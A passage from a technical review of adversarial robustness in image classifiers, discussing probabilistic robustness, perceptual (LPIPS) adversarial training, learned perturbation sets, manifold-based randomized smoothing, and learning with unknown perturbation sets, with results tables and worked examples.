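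Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, questioned whether every attacked picture should keep its original class. Up to 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures were misclassified under all four training methods they compared. They therefore gave the network a second, "dummy" version of each class for hard attacked pictures, and converted dummy answers back to the original class at test time. This conversion gives the wrong label when the attack has changed the picture's class. Such changes probably explain only a small part of the 40%, since Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 7% of their attacked test pictures invalid at the same radius.

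### Requiring the right answer on most of the set

Another way to relax the requirement is to tolerate errors on a small share of each perturbation set. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, call a classifier probabilistically robust at an example if

P(h(x + δ) ≠ y) ≤ ρ

where δ is drawn at random from the set and ρ is the tolerated share of errors. With ρ = 0.01, the classifier must be right on at least 99% of the set. To train for this, they draw random changes to each picture and minimise the average loss over roughly the worst share ρ of them.

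They analyse the problem that Dobriban and colleagues studied, with two normally distributed classes and an ℓ2 ball. For any fixed ρ above zero, the accuracy lost to probabilistic robustness shrinks towards zero at a rate of 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows. The loss from requiring the right answer on the whole ball doesn't shrink in this way.

This is because random changes in many dimensions hardly move an input towards the other class. With 3,072 dimensions, 99% of the perturbations in the ball move it in that direction by less than about 4% of the radius. The best linear classifier for this criterion is therefore also the best one against a deliberate attacker limited to about 4% of the radius. Accuracy falls less mostly because the classifier is protecting against a much weaker attacker.

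Real networks show the same difference. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Pictures with the right answer on 99% of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| Probabilistic | 93.82 | 0.71 | 88.55 |

Probabilistic training scores best on its own criterion and keeps nearly all of the clean accuracy, but it does not protect against PGD.

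Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, tried to keep more of that protection. Their method trains on randomised attacks and gives slightly less weight to the most damaging ones. Compared with PGD training, it raised a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's probability of resisting random noise from 95.26% to 95.53% at a noise scale of 0.1, and from 77.03% to 80.62% at 0.2. Accuracy under PGD attack fell from 45.80% to 32.53%.

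The probabilistic criterion reduces the conflict with the oracle. Random noise almost never turns a 3 into a 5, so a classifier can answer "5" for a 3 that has been redrawn as a 5 and still be right on 99% of the set around the original. But the criterion doesn't require that answer, and a classifier that keeps answering "3" scores just as well.

For random sensor noise, an error rate below 1% may be good enough, as long as the distribution used in training resembles the real noise. That limit is too weak when an attacker can search for errors, even without access to the network's gradients. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the set around a picture, an attacker who submits 100 random changes has a 63% chance of finding at least one error.

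## Can the set be learned from data or from human perception?

Most of the methods so far start from a norm ball and adjust its radius or relax what training requires inside it. Other researchers base the set's shape on measurements of what people notice, or on examples of how real images vary. A good set should exclude changes that alter the true label and include the harmless changes that matter in practice. The learned sets described here are better at including harmless changes than at excluding label-altering ones, largely because the procedures that produce them don't use the true label.

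### Measuring distance with a neural network

LPIPS, the learned measure of how different two pictures look, compares the activations that the pictures produce inside an image classifier. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it as follows:

1. Run both pictures through the network and record the activations at several layers. For AlexNet, they use five layers.
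2. Each position in a layer has one number per channel. Rescale these numbers so that their squares add up to 1.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of the number of positions in it, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Put all the numbers for each picture in one long list, and take the ℓ2 distance between the two lists.

Suppose a layer has two channels, with activations of 3 and 4 at some position. Rescaling gives 0.6 and 0.8. A change to the picture that doubles both activations leaves the rescaled values unchanged, so it adds nothing to the distance. A change that swaps the two activations gives 0.8 and 0.6, which differ from the original pair by 0.28 before step 3. LPIPS therefore measures changes in the relative strength of features at each position, not in their overall strength.

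The perturbation set contains every picture within an LPIPS distance ε of the original. It is meant to approximate the set of all changes that people can't notice. Perceptual adversarial training, or PAT, uses the usual min-max objective with this set. The search is harder than in a norm ball, because no simple formula projects a picture back into the set. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise

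loss − λ × max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

where x̃ is the altered picture and d is the LPIPS distance. The penalty is zero inside the set and grows outside it. During training, λ rises from 1 to 10 over ten steps, and the final picture may still lie outside the set. A slower version for testing increases λ further when necessary and then projects the picture back approximately.

Either a separate, fixed AlexNet or the classifier being trained can measure the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues tried both with ResNet-50 classifiers. They tested the classifiers on attacks that PAT had not used in training: ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, smooth warping, recolouring and, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, changes to JPEG coefficients. Union accuracy in the table covers all these attacks.

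| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, union | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 1.0 | 81.7 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 85.0 | 4.0 | 75.3 | 12.3 |
| All four attacks, "max" | 84.0 | 21.4 | not tested | not tested |
| PAT, measured by the classifier itself | 82.4 | 21.9 | 72.6 | 32.5 |
| PAT, measured by AlexNet | 71.6 | 27.8 | 75.7 | 25.5 |

On CIFAR-10, PAT matches or beats a network trained on all four test attacks, in a quarter of the training time. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that different kinds of changes that people find about equally noticeable have similar LPIPS distances but very different ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances. A moderate LPIPS radius can therefore cover them all, whereas an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball would have to be huge.

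Training on the broader set makes a network somewhat less robust to individual attacks. The CIFAR-10 network that measured its own distances had 30.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, compared with 49.0% for the network trained on ℓ∞. PAT attacks only the pictures that the network already classifies correctly. When Laidlaw and colleagues attacked every picture, union accuracy rose from 21.9% to 26.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.4% to 74.5%.

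PAT leaves networks highly vulnerable to attacks within its own perturbation set. When the distance was computed with AlexNet, the strongest LPIPS attack reduced the best ImageNet-100 network to 2.4% accuracy.

### Can an attacker fool the measuring network?

The network that computes LPIPS can make the same two kinds of error as any other classifier. The set will exclude harmless changes if the network is too sensitive to them, and include changes of class if it is not sensitive enough. Engstrom et al. and Feather et al. showed that the second error is possible by finding pictures that matched an original in an ordinary network's late activations but didn't look like it. Such a match is harder to achieve under LPIPS, which also compares early layers. Still, no measure of this kind is likely to be free of errors, because a distance that fitted the true labels perfectly would amount to a perfect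 classifier.

Laidlaw and colleagues reply mainly with a study of human perception on ImageNet-100. Participants saw two pictures for a second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and said whether the pictures were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. The average AlexNet distance for an attack correlated strongly (0.94) with how often people noticed the change. Even an untrained network gave distances that fitted people's answers better than ℓ2 did.

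Two of the seven attacks searched the LPIPS set directly, so they could have exploited blind spots in AlexNet. At an AlexNet distance of 0.5, people answered "different" for 9% of the pictures from one of these attacks and 27% from the other, compared with 4% of identical pairs. If AlexNet had large blind spots that were easy to find, these attacks would probably have changed the pictures more obviously.

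The study is weaker evidence about whether labels stayed the same, because a correlation between averages can hide individual pictures that changed a great deal. The attacks also searched for pictures that would fool a classifier, rather than ones that people would put in a different class. Someone who altered photographs by hand within the same LPIPS distance, as one researcher did with digits under an ℓ∞ bound, might find label changes that these attacks missed.

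The choice of network for measuring distance also matters a great deal. When Laidlaw and colleagues attacked one PAT network, its accuracy was 39.6% if they limited the perturbation's size as measured by the network's own activations, but only 2.4% if they used AlexNet's, even though they had chosen the two radii to be roughly equivalent. Either the two sets are very different, in which case they can't both be close to human perception, or the attack searches one of them poorly.

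Using the classifier to measure its own distances also risks making it over-invariant. If it stops responding to a change that alters an input's true class, the measured distance for that change shrinks and the change enters the set. Training then reinforces the classifier's insensitivity to it. Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training has the same weakness.

Like any limit based on what people notice, LPIPS leaves out harmless changes that are easy to see, such as stickers on an object. It is therefore best suited to subtle changes of many kinds.

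### Learning from pairs of pictures

Many visible changes, such as fog or a different light, have no convenient formula, but people can collect examples of them. Wong and Kolter start from pairs that each contain an original picture and an altered version of it. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three parts:

- The encoder sees both pictures and condenses the change into a short list of numbers, the code.
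- The decoder rebuilds the altered picture from the original and the code.
- The prior sees only the original and predicts which codes are likely.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes that are unlikely under the prior. The penalty keeps the codes for real changes near a known centre, so a ball of moderate radius contains most of them. The perturbation set consists of every image the decoder produces from the original and a code in that ball. A designer can then run PGD on the code instead of the pixels.

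Wong and Kolter say a learned set should have two properties. The necessary subset property requires that, for each real pair, the set around the original contains a close approximation of the altered picture. Sufficient likelihood requires that random draws from the set are reasonably likely to produce the altered picture. They prove that training the autoencoder well enough ensures both. The first property makes the set suitable for adversarial training, and the second makes it suitable for data augmentation.

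Neither property guarantees that the set excludes pictures of another class. A set containing every possible picture would satisfy the first. The second discourages such a set, because it would spread the probability too thinly. But a set could give most of its probability to real changes and still contain a few pictures of another class, and a worst-case search would tend to find them.

The pairs offer some protection. In their main experiment, Wong and Kolter used CIFAR-10 pictures with 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption at the highest severity. They also took the radius from the data, which is less arbitrary than using a customary value. Half of the real corruptions had codes within 3.9 of the centre, and three quarters within 10.2. The table gives the percentage of test pictures classified correctly. The "new corruptions" are three kinds left out when training networks on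 corruptions.

| Training | Clean | Known corruptions | New corruptions | Worst case within 3.9 | Worst case within 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Real corrupted pictures | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random draws from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Worst cases from the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
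| ℓ∞ ball (published network) | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training on the learned set lowers clean accuracy by only 0.6 points and raises accuracy on new corruptions by nearly 22 points. Networks trained on the learned set have an advantage in the last two columns, because the same set supplies the attacks. The columns for real corruptions are a fairer comparison, and in them training on random draws does as well as training on worst cases.

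Wong and Kolter also learned a set from photographs of about a thousand scenes, each taken under 25 lighting conditions. They trained models to label the material at every pixel. Under the worst lighting in the largest set, adversarial training on the learned set gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training on the real photographs. But on real changes of lighting, it gave 41.7%, compared with 45.2%. A designer who expects only ordinary variation would do better to train on the real photographs.

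A wooden table is still wooden under a different lamp, so both images in a lighting pair almost certainly have the same label. The person who collects the pairs acts as the oracle. But the decoder can also produce images that this person never judged, because the ball contains codes that match no picture in the collection.

### Learning from separate collections

Photographs of the same street sign in sun and in snow, taken from the same spot, are hard to find. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes a method that needs only a collection of sunny pictures and a separate collection of snowy ones. A generator G(x, δ) changes the conditions in picture x according to a few numbers δ. Training uses the usual min-max objective, with G(x, δ) in place of x + δ. To learn such generators, Robey mostly uses MUNIT, an existing method for translating pictures from one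 style to another. MUNIT separates a picture's content from its style, and δ is a pair of numbers that controls the style.

Robey compares three ways of using the generator in training. The first draws several values of δ and keeps the one with the highest loss, the second follows the gradient to search for a high-loss δ, and the third trains on all the values it draws. The two random-draw methods generally worked better than the gradient search. Drawing a single value often worked as well as keeping the worst of ten, which suggests that variety mattered more than finding the worst case.

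Classifiers trained on low-contrast photographs of house numbers and tested on high-contrast ones reached 35.2% accuracy with ordinary training and 60.2% with a learned contrast generator. PGD training reached 32.9%, but Robey used a perturbation budget of 0.3, about ten times the usual radius for colour photographs, so that result is weak evidence about norm balls in general.

A generator can also help with data it wasn't trained on. Robey trained one to change the brightness of German road signs and used it with a different collection of signs. Accuracy on dark pictures rose from 47.6% to 73.0%. In another test, the generator and the classifiers were trained only on clear pictures and pictures with light snow. In the heaviest snow, the classifiers trained with the generator were about 15 percentage points more accurate than those trained without it.

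One of Robey's digit experiments bears directly on over-invariance. In the training pictures, every 0 had a red background and every other digit had a blue one. All the test digits had red backgrounds. Ordinary training and PGD training both scored 9.8%, which is the share of zeros in the MNIST test set, so these networks had probably learned to classify every picture with a red background as a 0. Background colour was an overly robust feature, and training on small pixel changes did not correct the networks' reliance on it. The generator had learned to give any digit either background. Training with it removed the correlation between colour and label and raised accuracy to 97.5%.

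This worked because the generator changed the colour and left the digit alone. Robey assumes that every generator preserves the label, but the formal criterion for learning one compares whole collections of images and doesn't check whether each image keeps its label. Suppose the sunny and snowy collections each contain equal numbers of stop signs and speed-limit signs. A generator that turned sunny stop signs into snowy speed-limit signs, and sunny speed-limit signs into snowy stop signs, would match the snowy collection as well as one that preserved the labels. MUNIT's design makes such swaps less likely but doesn't rule them out. The generator's quality also matters. When Robey used generators from very early in their training, which produced little but noise, the classifiers were about as accurate as those trained without a generator.

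### Following the directions in which data vary

A designer can also estimate the shape of the set from the dataset alone. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, do this for certified defences. They adapt randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If at least a share p of noisy copies would get that answer, where p is above one half, it provably stays the same within an ℓ2 distance of

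r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Ordinary smoothing adds equal noise in every direction, so the certified region is a ball.

Niazi and colleagues instead find the 500 training examples closest to the input. They calculate the directions in which these neighbours vary and the variance λⱼ along each direction, then add noise in proportion to this variation. The certified region is an ellipsoid that extends r√λⱼ along direction j, so it is longer in directions where the neighbours vary more and has no extent in directions where they don't vary.

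The two-pixel pictures illustrate the benefit and risk of this. Suppose the neighbours of (0.6, 0.4) differ mainly in overall brightness, so both pixels rise and fall together. The fitted ellipsoid might extend 0.5 in that direction but only 0.05 in the direction that brightens one pixel and darkens the other. The table compares this ellipsoid with a ball under two possible oracles.

| Set around (0.6, 0.4) | A means the left pixel is brighter | A means the left pixel is above 0.3 |
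|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.2 | contains some Bs | contains only As |
| Fitted ellipsoid | contains only As | contains some Bs |

If brightness is irrelevant to the label, the ellipsoid is the better set because it covers large changes in brightness and avoids the nearby Bs. But if brightness determines the label, the ellipsoid is longest in the wrong direction. The neighbours' pixel values are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which set is right.

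Niazi and colleagues give the example of a lesion in an X-ray becoming slightly larger or smaller. If the label indicates whether a lesion is present, some growth is harmless, but enough shrinkage would remove the lesion and change the label. If the label indicates how advanced the disease is, even growth may change it. The same problem arises in their main experiment, where the classifier decides whether a face is smiling. They list altered smiles and open or closed mouths among the variations that their noise produces. The method chooses neighbours by pixel distance, without using labels, so it can add noise along a direction that turns a smile into a straight face. A certificate that extended far enough in such a direction would prove that the classifier was over-invariant.

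The certified regions may be too small for that to happen often. With 100 noisy copies per picture, the test can certify r only up to about 1.5σ, so at σ = 0.5 the ellipsoid extends at most 0.75 standard deviations of the neighbours' variation in any direction. A real neighbour differs in hundreds of directions at once. If it differs by about one standard deviation in each of 499, its distance on the same scale is about 22. The ellipsoid therefore probably contains few or no real neighbours. That makes label changes inside it less likely, but the certificate then covers only a little of the variation between real faces.

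Niazi and colleagues count a picture towards certified accuracy if the smoothed classifier gets it right with any radius above zero. On 100 pictures of faces at σ = 0.5, their method scored 91% and ordinary smoothing 45%. Much of this gap comes from the amount of noise, because ordinary smoothing at the same σ changes the picture about six times as much. They therefore ran two further comparisons with noise of equal overall size:

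| Noise | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions, full size | 45 | 45 |
| Equal in all directions, reduced to the same size as the fitted noise | 80 | 47 |
| Equal, but only in directions where neighbours differ | 89 | 82 |
| Fitted to the neighbours' variation | 91 | 86 |

Most of the remaining advantage comes from leaving out directions in which the neighbours don't differ. Fitting the amount of noise to each direction adds only a few points. The 45% score in the first row is also less impressive than it seems, because at high noise the smoothed classifier mostly predicted "no smile".

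They also applied the method to CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. Some of the captions it could choose from were wrong because a noun had been replaced with a word related to danger. At σ = 0.1, CLIP chose an altered caption for 22.8% of the pictures when smoothed with fitted noise and 33.0% with equal noise. Either kind of smoothing could make this mistake more common than it was without smoothing, so even noise fitted to the data can blur differences in meaning.

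### Learning without knowing the set

A designer might also respond to successful attacks without describing the set. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies this approach. The learner can show a classifier and a training example to an attacker. A perfect attacker either returns an altered version of the example that the classifier gets wrong or reports that the set contains none.

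A finite list of candidate rules shows why this can work. Suppose there are a million rules for a task with two labels, and at least one of them is right on every input in every perturbation set. The learner classifies by majority vote and proceeds as follows:

1. Ask the attacker to fool the majority vote on each training example.
2. After a successful attack, remove every rule that got the altered input wrong. The vote was wrong, so this removes at least half of the remaining rules.
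3. Repeat until the attacker fails on every training example.

The fully robust rule is never eliminated. Halving a million rules 20 times would leave less than one, so the attacker can succeed at most 19 times. This limit holds for any perturbation set, however large.

Many useful classes contain infinitely many rules. For these, the Littlestone dimension replaces the number of halvings. It measures how many mistakes a learner can be forced to make when examples arrive one at a time. Montasser and colleagues use it, together with the VC dimension, another measure of complexity, to bound the number of attacks and training examples needed for robustness to carry over to new inputs. Their bounds hold for perturbation sets of any shape. But the Littlestone dimension can be infinite even for a simple class, such as all rules that compare one number with a threshold, and the halving argument then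 gives no limit.

The guarantees concern robustness to whatever the attacker is allowed to do, so an oracle is still needed. Suppose the attacker redraws a 3 as a 5 and the learner records the result as another 3. Step 2 then permanently removes every rule that correctly answers "5", including the rule that always agrees with people, and leaves only rules that ignore the change. Someone therefore has to check each successful attack before the learner uses it. There are at most 19 successful attacks, so a person could check them by hand, but PGD training produces a new altered picture for every example in every round.
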